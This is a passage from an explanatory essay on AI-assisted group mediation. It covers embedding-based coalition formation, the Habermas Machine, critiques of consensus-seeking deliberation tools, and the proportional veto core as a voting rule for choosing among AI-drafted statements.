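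The mediator then calculates the weighted average of the two coalitions' embeddings. This average is a list of 512 numbers, which no program in the system can turn into a sentence. So GPT-3.5 writes ten sentences that merge the two proposals, the encoder embeds them, and the mediator proposes the one whose embedding is closest to the average. The members also vote by embedding distance, so the encoder determines both which sentence is proposed and how everyone votes.

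Briman and colleagues compare five mediators, which differ in what they ask GPT-3.5 to write.

| Mediator | Request to GPT-3.5 | Mean number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Ten sentences that aggregate the two proposals | 4.8 |
| Option 2 | Ten sentences that blend them into one idea | 5.1 |
| Option 3 | Ten sentences that combine them into one thought | 5.5 |
| Option 4 | One sentence that aggregates them | 7.5 |
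| Option 5 | A completely random sentence | 41.8 |

Merged sentences produced a majority far sooner than random ones did, and choosing among ten drafts was faster than using a single draft. The wording of the request made little difference. When reporting these numbers, Briman and colleagues name Option 1 as the fastest, which the table supports, but later in the discussion they credit Option 2 with needing the fewest rounds.

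The numbers must come from groups of ten, the smallest size in the study. Each successful proposal joins at most two coalitions, so a coalition of five needs at least four successful proposals. For a group of twenty the minimum is nine, well above 4.8. In a regression on the text runs, the number of rounds was about 1.01 times the number of members, minus 4. For 1,000 members that is roughly 1,000 rounds, which a program can handle easily, but real people would have to keep voting on new sentences.

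### Members who almost never say no

The regression also shows that the votes did little to constrain the mediator. If everyone in both coalitions accepts every proposal, the number of coalitions falls by one each round, so 40 members need at most 39 rounds. On the map, the corresponding regression gives about 57 rounds for 40 members without discipline, so members often rejected proposals. The regression for sentences gives 36. The simplest explanation is that the simulated members accepted nearly everything and the process ended when about four coalitions were left.

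A run that Briman and colleagues print in full fits this pattern exactly. Its topic is how to fight for the rights of minorities. Ten members put forward six proposals' worth of mergers, none failed, and four coalitions remained, with five, two, two and one members. The winning five had started with these wishes:

- Join or support organisations that advance minority rights.
- Talk to friends and family.
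- Vote for candidates who put minority rights first.
- Support minority-owned businesses.
- Stand in solidarity during protests.

The five members ended up with the sentence "Participate in protests to show solidarity", though only one of them had asked for protests. In the last round, the mediator merged a general sentence about advocacy and minority rights with the wish about voting, but the result mentions neither advocacy nor voting. In the model, all five members prefer it to the status quo. Each member is represented only by a sentence, so there was no person to ask, and someone who wanted to talk to her family might not want to go to a protest.

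These wishes don't conflict either, so a group could adopt all ten without anyone giving anything up. The request for different sentences about global warming has the same weakness, since different suggestions for solving a problem need not conflict. A mediator that performs well on compatible suggestions has not yet been tested with someone like Eva in the housing cooperative.

The choice of status quo could also explain the high acceptance. Its position is random in the map simulations, but Briman and colleagues don't say which sentence they used in the text simulations. If that sentence has nothing to do with global warming, almost any sentence about global warming will be closer to every member's ideal, and the vote only tests whether the mediator stayed on topic. It would be much harder to propose something members prefer if the status quo were already a reasonable climate policy. Even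 the mediator that proposed random sentences eventually reached a majority, so either some of its sentences were closer to members' ideals than the status quo, or flexible members accepted sentences that weren't.

*Coalition Formation Demo*, a web version of the algorithm, makes the choice of status quo visible by having the user type it in. In this version all the members vote on each proposal, so A from the three-member example could vote. The introduction includes a guarantee that everyone in the winning coalition "genuinely prefers the result", but the algorithm still tests this by measuring the distance between two embeddings.

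That test also favours the mediator's own method. Option 1 picks the draft closest to the average of two embeddings, and the members then approve drafts close to their own embeddings, so it should be expected to save rounds. The drop from 7.5 rounds to 4.8 shows that the selection step works as designed, but people might prefer the drafts it rejects. In the cooperative, for instance, the mediator would probably discard a draft about when the music stops, the one idea that could satisfy everybody, because it would lie farther from the average of two closing times than a draft with a third closing time.

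### Does a closer sentence win more approval?

Nobody rated the sentences in the study, so its results rest on the assumption that closer texts get more approval. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this assumption in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, using 11 datasets from online deliberations on topics including abortion, Brexit, campus protests and a minimum wage. All 1,462 participants had written something in their own words and rated or voted on other statements.

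Closeness does partly predict approval. Blair and colleagues ranked the statements each participant had voted on by their similarity to the participant's own text, then divided them into fifths. With all four encoders, the approval rate rose with each closer fifth, and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the closest fifth than in the most distant.

For a stricter test they took pairs of statements of which a participant had liked one better than the other, and checked whether the preferred one was closer to the participant's own text. Guessing would get half of these right. The four encoders got between 58% and 65%. This is nearly the same task as a vote in the model, where the encoder has to tell whether a member prefers the compromise or the status quo. Suppose an encoder is right 65% of the time, errs equally often in both directions, and faces compromises that really are better than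 the status quo half the time. Then, of five simulated members who accept a compromise, only about three would accept it if they were real. (Briman and colleagues use a different encoder, so its rate may be higher or lower.)

Part of even this modest success comes from wording. People who share an opinion often use the same words for it, so an encoder can appear to detect shared opinions when it is only detecting shared vocabulary. To separate the two, Blair and colleagues had a language model rewrite participants' texts, once to express the same opinion in different words and once to reverse the opinion while keeping most of the words. In one example, a participant writes that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" produces a sentence whose similarity to the original is 0.87, higher than the 0.82 for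 a paraphrase that agrees with the participant.

Across 875 such cases, the best of the four encoders ranked the agreeing text first 48% of the time, which is about chance. The other three did so 27%, 8% and 6% of the time. When wording and opinion conflicted, the encoders mostly ranked the texts by wording.

The cosine formula explains why. For embeddings of length 1, the similarity of two texts a and x is a sum of products, and it can be split into two parts:

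a · x = (part from stance) + (part from wording and style)

The cosine counts stance and wording equally, but only stance matters for approval. For example, the reversed sentence's 0.87 might consist of −0.05 from stance and 0.92 from wording, and the other sentence's 0.82 of 0.05 from stance and 0.77 from wording. The reversed sentence then scores higher even though its stance is worse.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found the same weakness with plain negation. Eight of nine encoders rated the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as more similar to its negation than to a news-style paraphrase, which said that a polar bear study may boost the fight against obesity. The ninth rated the two as equally similar. In a larger collection of sentence pairs, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in about 23%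 of the pairs that people had judged nearly equivalent, and in 52% of those judged roughly equivalent.

This is a serious problem for a mediator, because people who disagree about a rule often differ by one word. A member can also find a sentence unacceptable because of one word, even if they agree with the rest. The distance averages over the whole sentence, so it cannot represent that one word as a reason to reject the sentence.

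Blair and colleagues improved the encoders by training them on artificial cases in which wording and opinion conflict, which teaches them to give less weight to wording. The best encoder's score rose from 48% to 80% on the conflicting texts, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on real participants' preferences.

Votes on the topic itself helped more. Blair and colleagues used some participants' votes to learn how to reduce each embedding to 20 numbers, so that short distances predict approval. Distances in this smaller space correctly predicted 78% of the real preferences of participants whose votes the program hadn't seen. About 50 comparisons on a topic were enough to do better than the generally trained encoder. So the ideal-point model that Briman and colleagues borrow may describe people reasonably well once a mediator has collected some real votes and learned from them which differences between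 texts matter to people. Even then, Blair and colleagues advise against using such embeddings to make binding decisions.

### Old models and unasked people

The language models in the study are old. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models it is retiring, the GPT-3.5 version was due to shut down on 28 September 2026. Briman and colleagues also tried GPT-3 Davinci and GPT-4o mini and report the same patterns, without giving the numbers. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini, the newest of the three, on 14 January 2027. Today's models would surely write better merged sentences and be less likely to turn a wish about voting into a call for protests. But better sentences don't help much if the encoder then picks the wrong draft or miscounts the votes.

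Briman and colleagues make further simplifying assumptions. Their mediator knows every member's ideal point, for example because the members have disclosed it, and they assume that no one misreports it. Members care only about the distance to their ideal, so they don't mind who else is in a coalition. They can't talk to each other or change their minds. The mediator plans only one merger at a time, although it could predict every vote in advance. In the cooperative, it could have skipped 11:17 and 10:18 and immediately proposed a closing time that seven members accept.

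For future work, they propose trying the system in decentralised autonomous organisations and on Wikipedia, and studying whether people adopt it. They also want to protect minorities with rules that give each part of a group influence in proportion to its size. At present, a text needs the support of only half the members, and the process ends without asking the other half.

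## A mediator trained on people's votes: the Habermas Machine

The members in Briman and colleagues' simulations vote by embedding distance. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead trained a mediator on the ratings and votes of several thousand people. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which much of the same team later turned into the Habermas Machine.

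The researchers wrote 152 questions about current British debates and had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, generate 3,500 in the same style. After removing those likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory answers, they had 2,922. In total, 3,211 people in 746 groups wrote down their opinions on such questions. Participants then rated machine-written group statements for agreement and quality, each on a seven-point scale.

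### From three opinions to one statement

Bakker and colleagues print an example picked at random from the questions that divided a group of three opinions. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The participants wrote, in short:

- The higher limits are fine, but some lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, should come down and be better enforced.
- Yes, because driving fast pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people, and hardly shortens the average journey.
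- The limits are mainly fine, and it is good that they are lower around schools and parks.

A version of Chinchilla, fine-tuned on highly rated statements, drafted 16 candidates. A second model predicted how much each of the three participants would agree with each candidate, and the program chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement. In the winning statement, the group believes that current speed limits are appropriate. It wants stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and more education about the effects of fast driving on fuel efficiency and pollution.

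All three participants can find some of their own views in the statement, but two of them wanted at least some limits lowered, and it leaves every limit unchanged. The participant who worried about pollution asked for lower limits, and the statement offers an information campaign instead.

### Scores for each person, and what to do with them

The model that predicts agreement is a personalised reward model. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and scores the statement. To train it, Bakker and colleagues had each participant rate six statements, which makes 15 pairs. They dropped ties and excluded participants whose ratings changed too much when they rated the same statements again. The model learned to give the higher score to the statement the person preferred in each pair.

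To combine the scores uᵢ of n people, they used a family of welfare functions:

W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α = 0, W is the average. As α grows, the least satisfied members count for more, and in the limit W is the egalitarian welfare. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead. In the housing cooperative, closing at half past ten beats the draft with the music clause by 7.2 to 5.8 when α = 0 and by 6.1 to 5.6 when α = 2. When α = 3, the draft with the music clause wins by 5.5 to 5.4.

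With real participants, the choice of welfare function did not reliably change the group's average or lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues point out that the statements with the highest predicted average rating already did well with the strongest dissenters. Also, 16 drafts by the same model may be so alike that every welfare function leads to much the same choice.

Participants preferred the statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. In 41% of the rounds where the group started out divided, at least one statement won at least some agreement from every member. Participants also preferred their favourite statement to their favourite of each other's opinions 65% of the time, but this comparison favoured the statements because nobody had written their opinion to win over the group.

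A more telling test checked whether the model was just writing statements that anyone would like. For some statements, the program left out one or two members' opinions without telling them. Those members agreed with the statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale than the members whose opinions it used, but they rated its quality about the same. So the statements depended somewhat on the particular people in the group.

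### The Habermas Machine step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added real votes and a round of criticism. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of deliberation. It works like a human mediator who sees each party privately, and the participants know that an algorithm writes the statements. For each question, a group of up to five people goes through these steps:

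1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A fine-tuned Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and the simulated election to get several statements.
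5. The members rate and rank these statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The program drafts and selects revised statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rank these as well.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

This takes about 15 minutes. In the speed-limit example, the participant who worried about pollution could have used step 6 to object that the current limits are not appropriate. A revised draft could then have proposed lower limits in built-up areas, which another participant had also asked for.

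The reward model again learns from pairs of statements. If rᵢ(x) is the score it gives statement x for person i, the probability that this person prefers x to y is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y))))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. The program uses the scores only to rank the candidates for each person, so it no longer has to assume that one person's 9 equals another's. The drawback is that it uses a majoritarian voting rule, which Chooi and colleagues criticise.

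### Which part does the work?

Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. In their 2026 essay, they conclude that the simulated election, meaning the reward model together with the voting rule, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. In the 2022 version, fine-tuning the model that writes the drafts contributed more than selecting among them. Fine-tuning raised agreement by 0.40 on the scale of the statistical model, and selection added 0.12. A better reward model may explain the change, since the later one was trained on data from 2,473 people and the earlier one on data from 1,524.

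In the 2024 paper, the reward model also predicted better than a much larger model that had no training for the task, a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro. That larger model is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence of how today's models would do. It also doesn't show how often either model is right about a person.

Errors do less damage here than in a system that never consults the members, because members still vote on the drafts they see. But if the reward model mispredicts a member's preferences, the group may never see a draft it would have liked. The essay suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and having the system ask them questions when its predictions are uncertain. It also mentions that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample.

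### Against human mediators

The study had 5,734 participants. That total must include people who provided training data, because the groups in the separate experiments add up to only about 2,950.

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members saw one statement by their mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated them higher in quality.

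That is a real but modest lead over people who are not professional mediators. The experiment also left out the critiques, so it provides little evidence about how the machine compares with someone who can listen to objections and try again. At Camp David, most of the American team's work came after the first draft.

Length explains part of the result. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and participants tended to prefer longer statements. The machine's lead in agreement remained after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to be the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's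 view.

The critiques helped. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised winner to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it simply because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues had 50 new groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that had not. The groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

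### Did people change their minds?

Before and after the session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentage on one side and the percentage on the other. A group of five scores 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if everyone is on the same side.

This number rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and not moving in 60%.

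In 75 further groups, participants rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement, and their agreement did not change, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to cause the convergence. But groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from the mediated procedure, regardless of who writes the statement. In groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

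The participants so far came from a crowdsourcing platform. To test a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that recruits citizens' assemblies, to find 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and their groups converged too. On five questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups:

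| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not move.

The participants may have shifted because they heard good arguments, which is what a citizens' assembly is for. But every group had the same mediator, which could have nudged them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved more towards a position when more of the mediator's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. The estimate was positive (0.11, standard error 0.07), so the test doesn't rule out some influence.

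### How much weight the minority got

To find out whose opinions a statement reflected, Tessler and colleagues turned to embeddings. For each question they embedded one sentence that fully agrees with the position and one that fully disagrees. The line between these two points serves as a scale for stance. If a is the agreeing sentence, d the disagreeing one and x any other text, the position of x on this scale is

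p(x) = ((x − d) · (a − d)) / |a − d|²

This is 0 for the disagreeing sentence and 1 for the agreeing one. The measure ignores differences that do not lie along the line, such as most differences in style, so it suits the job better than plain embedding distance, which mixes stance with wording. It is still rough. The positions of participants' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the ratings they gave, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

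The next step is to model the statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions and find the weights that fit best. Suppose the majority's opinions lie at 0.8, the minority's at 0.2 and the statement at 0.62. Then the minority has a weight of 0.3, because 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues think it rose because the first statement leans towards the majority, so the minority has more to criticise. The machine then uses these critiques, along with the original opinions, to write the revision. Most participants preferred the revised statements, which suggests that the majority didn't mind the change much.

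The scale measures how much a text sounds like each side, so a weight of 0.36 does not mean 36% of the concessions. For example, the sentence about pollution in the speed-limit statement probably moves the statement's embedding towards the participant who wanted lower limits, even though that participant gets no lower limits.

### Is agreement the right aim?

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, thinks the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people who deliberate must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and he even calls consensus unattainable. For him, the important things are that people exchange reasons and that any result stays open to challenge. A machine that succeeds only when it produces an agreement has no good way to end a discussion between people whose positions cannot be reconciled. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial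 Deliberation?*, grants that AI can help deliberation but worries about how using it to generate consensus affects the nature of agreement and people's autonomy.

In their essay, Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can be modest. People may accept a statement as a basis for further discussion without believing all of it. The statement can also describe a disagreement, for example by recording that the group agrees on one point but not another, and leave the second point to a vote or negotiation. They want the machine's texts to be proposals that people can reject.

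This answers part of the objection. The members' ratings show when a group has failed to agree, so a discussion can end without agreement. But the program selects drafts by predicted preference and does not separately check whether they report disagreement accurately. A statement that describes the conflict will win only if people like it better than one that glosses over it. In the speed-limit example, the winning text did not mention that anyone wanted lower limits.

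Palomo Hernández also objects to who sets the agenda. For the 2024 study, Chinchilla generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples. The researchers then removed those that might provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. He concedes that this was a feature of the experiments and that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

### Participants who never talk to each other

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares the participants to people in isolated pods and doubts that they are deliberating at all. He argues that people learn to understand and respect their opponents through the friction of dealing with each other, and he notes that the study did not measure trust, respect or empathy. Palomo Hernández also argues that participants who only write opinions and evaluate texts have no chance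 to defend their views to each other.

The essay accepts that something is lost when people write in private, but they may also be more candid because nobody in the group can judge them. In surveys after the discussions, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Many also said they had learned about other viewpoints. Tessler and colleagues call it an open question whether an agreement can last if the people who have to carry it out don't trust each other.

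These results don't show how the machine compares with a conversation, because no group in the study talked. The groups without a mediator only read and rated each other's opinions. A program can also help while people talk to each other. The essay cites a study of an automated moderator on Stanford's platform for online deliberation, in which participants rated the discussions as highly as ones with human moderators on several measures.

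### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of up to five people because the first model could take in only a handful of opinions at a time. Newer models have largely removed that limit. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the amount of text the leading models can take in grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, and Gemini 1.5 could already take in a thousand opinions.

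A harder problem is that the machine's statements might become bland, and nobody can easily check a summary of a thousand opinions for views that no participant held. The essay proposes dividing a thousand residents among 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine writing a statement of common ground for each table. It would then treat the statements from each set of ten tables as the opinions of a new group, which gives ten statements, and finally combine these into one. The residents could inspect all 111 statements and see where something was left out.

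Nobody at a table has to read more than ten opinions, so each step is about as easy to check as the original experiments. But the tables could worsen the effect of the majoritarian voting rule. Suppose a position's only supporters are six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. If the majority decides at every level, this position wins with 216 supporters out of 1,000. This is a worst case, because the machine usually blends opinions, but a minority spread evenly across the tables could still lose a little influence at every step. Tessler and colleagues say that the method still needs testing in real settings.

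### Work on the design since 2024

The researchers have published their questions and participants' ratings, and *Habermas Machine Dataset* describes files with the pairwise comparisons and final rankings. Others can use these real votes to test a new voting rule or a new way of predicting preferences without recruiting anyone. The essay also points to early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, which users of X write to add context to misleading posts.

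Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a mediator that would answer some of the critics, though so far it exists only as a blueprint. It would choose among drafts by

α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure

Coverage measures how well a draft represents each cluster of opinions, and diversity measures how well it represents minorities. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Each draft would also have to include a line listing the conflicts it leaves unresolved, so the machine could no longer gain approval by omitting them. Participants and facilitators would agree in advance on limits for the four weights.

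Participants could also ask where a clause came from. To answer, the program would remove a contribution, rewrite the clause without it and compare the two versions. Anyone who felt misrepresented could challenge a clause, normally up to three times per round, and people from underrepresented clusters would get more challenges. Participants would have the final say on the text, including the right to veto it.

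The measurements are again the weak point, because coverage, diversity and erasure all rely on embedding similarity. Zaghouani suggests treating a cluster as underrepresented when its similarity to the draft falls below 0.7. The reversed sentence about religion and politics from Blair, Procaccia and Tambe would pass this test, so a draft could state the opposite of what a minority wants and still count as representing it. Zaghouani recommends first calibrating the threshold against human judgments, but calibration can't fix an encoder that mostly compares wording.

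## Choosing a statement that no sizeable minority would block

Suppose the Habermas Machine drafts 100 statements for a group. Ninety-nine are neutral summaries that members regard as interchangeable, and one insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult best, the Schulze method picks it, however many neutral summaries there are. Chooi and colleagues use this example to argue against majoritarian rules. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the machine's statements on average across many groups. Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group, and they find one in the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

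### Blocking power in proportion to size

The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no voter or group of voters can block. Suppose ten voters rank 100 statements. Three voters are 30% of the total, so they can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70 other statements to it. A single voter must prefer more than 90 other statements, so she can block only her nine least favourite. Six voters must all prefer the same set of more than 40, and all ten can block a statement if they all prefer the same single alternative.

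In general, a bloc T of the n voters can block statement a if everyone in T prefers each statement in some set S to a, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n

where μ(S) is the share of all statements that belong to S. In the example with the insult, suppose 40% of the voters prefer every neutral draft to it. They need more than 60% of the statements and have 99%, so they block the insult. A minority of 2% could do the same. The other 60% can't block the neutral drafts in return, because the insult is only 1% of the statements and they would need more than 40%.

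In the housing cooperative example, Dan and Eva both rank closing at midnight last. As two of the five members, they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They prefer the other two of the three drafts to midnight, which is 67%, so they can block it. Ada, Bram and Chloe all rank the draft with the music clause last and can block that one. Only half past ten is left. The Schulze method picked midnight and egalitarian welfare picked the music clause, so each of the three rules selects a different draft.

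Eva would still rather keep the eight o'clock rule than close at half past ten. But she is only a fifth of the group, and the definition doesn't involve the status quo. If the cooperative needs its members' consent, it still has to ask them whether they accept the winner.

### Critical epsilon

The approximate version of the core makes blocking a little harder. A bloc now needs

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

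With ε = 0.05, the three voters out of ten need more than 75 statements to block, instead of more than 70. The critical epsilon of a statement is the smallest ε at which no bloc can block it, so lower is better. It equals the largest value of μ(S) + |T|/n − 1 over all blocs, or zero if that value is negative. The insult scores 0.99 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.39. In the cooperative, half past ten scores 0, midnight 0.07 and the music clause 0.27.

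A group of 100 voters contains about 10³⁰ possible blocs, too many to check one by one. Chooi and colleagues instead turn the search into a network-flow problem, which a computer solves quickly.

### Why there is always such a statement

Moulin's proof uses a procedure called vote by veto. In the example with ten voters and 100 statements, nine voters take turns, each striking out the ten statements they like least from those remaining. The tenth voter then strikes out nine, which leaves one statement.

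Suppose three voters could block the survivor because they all prefer the same 71 statements to it. Together, these three have struck out at least 29 statements. The survivor was available each time, so the voter who struck out a statement liked it less than the survivor. None of the 29 can therefore be among the 71. The 71, the 29 and the survivor add up to 101 statements, but there are only 100, so three voters cannot block the survivor. The same argument rules out blocs of any other size.

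The order of the voters can affect which statement survives, so such a procedure doesn't treat them equally, as Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) point out in *Computing the proportional veto core*. Their alternative, veto by consumption, has everyone strike out statements at the same time and at the same speed. They also show that the core can be large, containing half the candidates on average if voters rank them at random. When many statements have a critical epsilon of zero, Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one among them with the highest Borda score, which gives a statement a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

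With infinitely many possible statements, the exact core can be empty. For example, if every voter always prefers the next statement on an endless list, all the voters together can block any statement on it. The approximate core is never empty, because each of the n voters strikes out a share (1 − ε)/n of the statements, which leaves a share of at least ε.

### How many drafts and questions it takes

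A language model can keep drawing new statements, though it can't list every possible one. Each draw has a probability of at least ε of being in the approximate core. Sixty drafts therefore give a 95% chance of including a statement with a critical epsilon of at most 0.05. By the same formula, the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts guarantee a 95% chance only of including one with a critical epsilon of at most 0.19.

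It takes more work to find out which draft is the good one. Chooi and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw τ statements.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which of the remaining statements she likes least, and remove it.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

For a failure probability of at most δ, they set

τ = (8/ε²) ln[(32/(ε²δ)) ln(32/(ε²δ))]

The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, so a town and a country need the same number of questions. For each drawn statement outside the approximate core, the sample only has to contain roughly the right proportion of voters from one bloc that can block the statement, and roughly the right proportion of the statements that bloc prefers to it. The sample doesn't have to represent every possible bloc accurately.

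With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, τ is about 10,800. No voter can be expected to pick the worst of that many statements. Voters could compare two statements at a time, but that would take about 58 million comparisons. At this scale, only a program that predicts people's preferences could make the choices, and the guarantee would then depend on its predictions. The formula is a worst-case bound, though, and much smaller samples did well in the experiments.

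No other method can do fundamentally better. Suppose there are only two statements, and half the voters prefer each. If the model writes one of them slightly more than 51% of the time, only that one is in the core for ε = 0.01. Finding out which one it is is like distinguishing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that does so 49% of the time, which takes thousands of tosses. The number grows with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. The same argument applies to the number of questions when the voters, rather than the drafts, are almost evenly split.

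### Whose statements count

The guarantee depends heavily on which statements the model tends to write. Suppose it writes ten drafts for the cooperative: one with midnight, one with half past ten, and eight versions of the music clause that each member ranks equally. Ada, Bram and Chloe now prefer only two drafts to the music clause, but they would need to prefer more than four to block it. Dan and Eva prefer eight drafts to half past ten, which is enough to block it. The music clause wins, although no member has changed their mind. The Schulze method would still pick midnight.

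Chooi and colleagues want this dependence because it makes a rare insult easy to block. They accept that the voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. One candidate is a base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to be an assistant, since such models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is to pick voters at random and have a model write from each one's perspective.

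The second option gives a hostile majority most of the statements. Suppose 60% of the voters would write insults and prefer any insult to any neutral statement. They can block all the neutral statements. To block an insult, the minority must prefer more than 60% of the statements to it, and only 40% are neutral. If its members agree on which insults are milder, they can block all but the mildest third of the insults, but the chosen statement will still be an insult.

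Chooi and colleagues also consider making a statement's probability proportional to the total satisfaction it gives. Under this weighting, a statement is the only one in the core if a clear majority ranks it first and it provides more than half of the satisfaction summed across all statements. So the veto core doesn't always prevent a majority from getting its first choice.

### Tests on simulated voters

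The experiments used 815 personas, invented adults with detailed profiles, such as a 72-year-old Catholic nurse and Republican who collects vintage medical equipment. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues repeatedly selected 100 personas. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one statement from each persona's perspective and ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. It ranked them in stages, each time picking the top ten and bottom ten of the statements that remained, because asking a model for a full ranking at once often produced nearly the same ranking for very different personas.

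Chooi and colleagues applied the voting rules to only 20 voters and 20 statements, but calculated the critical epsilon of each winner from all 100. They also had a GPT model write new statements from the topic alone, or from the topic plus the 20 statements, the rankings or the voters' profiles. In another test, all the voters were conservatives.

| Method | Abortion, mixed voters | Other five topics, mixed voters | Abortion, conservatives | Other five topics, conservatives |
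|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0–0.0014 | 0.0013 | 0–0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005–0.0025 | – | – |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0040 | – | – |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050–0.0233 | – | – |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0460 | – | – |
| GPT, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0045–0.0200 | 0.2775 | 0.0050–0.0843 |
| GPT with statements | 0.0055 | 0.0090–0.0238 | 0.2313 | 0.0178–0.0393 |
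| GPT with statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0025–0.0095 | 0.1980 | 0.0048–0.0295 |
| GPT with voters' profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0040–0.0105 | 0.1065 | 0.0010–0.0088 |
| Random new statement | 0.0700 | 0.0073–0.0110 | 0.1360 | 0.0135–0.1013 |

The numbers are mean critical epsilons. Veto by consumption does best, but it is the only voting rule here designed to satisfy this measure. Plurality, which counts only first choices, does worse than picking a statement at random on all six topics, because it ignores how much everyone else dislikes the winner.

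Most of the differences are small. With 100 voters, an epsilon of 0.01 is one person, and 58 to 74% of all statements had a critical epsilon of zero. That share is less surprising given that GPT-5 mini was instructed to write statements that bridge different viewpoints. On abortion, the Schulze winner was in the exact core in 75% of runs, and the winner of veto by consumption was in it in 95%. The Schulze method's bad results were also much worse, with a 99th percentile critical epsilon of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for veto by consumption.

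Chooi and colleagues write that the GPT statements beat many standard rules, including Schulze. Their figures support this for abortion, but on the other topics Schulze was usually better. GPT was also unreliable at using rankings. When it had to choose among the 100 existing statements on abortion, its score worsened from 0.0013 without the voters' rankings to 0.0593 with them, which is almost as bad as a random choice.

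With conservative voters, the abortion statements GPT wrote from the topic alone scored 0.28, twice as bad as a random statement, and none were in the exact core. The same method scored 0.02 with progressive voters, so the middle ground GPT presents on abortion is far from the middle for some groups. Giving GPT profiles of the voters helped, but counting votes with veto by consumption worked much better. Today's models are more capable than GPT-5 mini and might adapt better to the group, but a model given only the topic has no information about who will vote.

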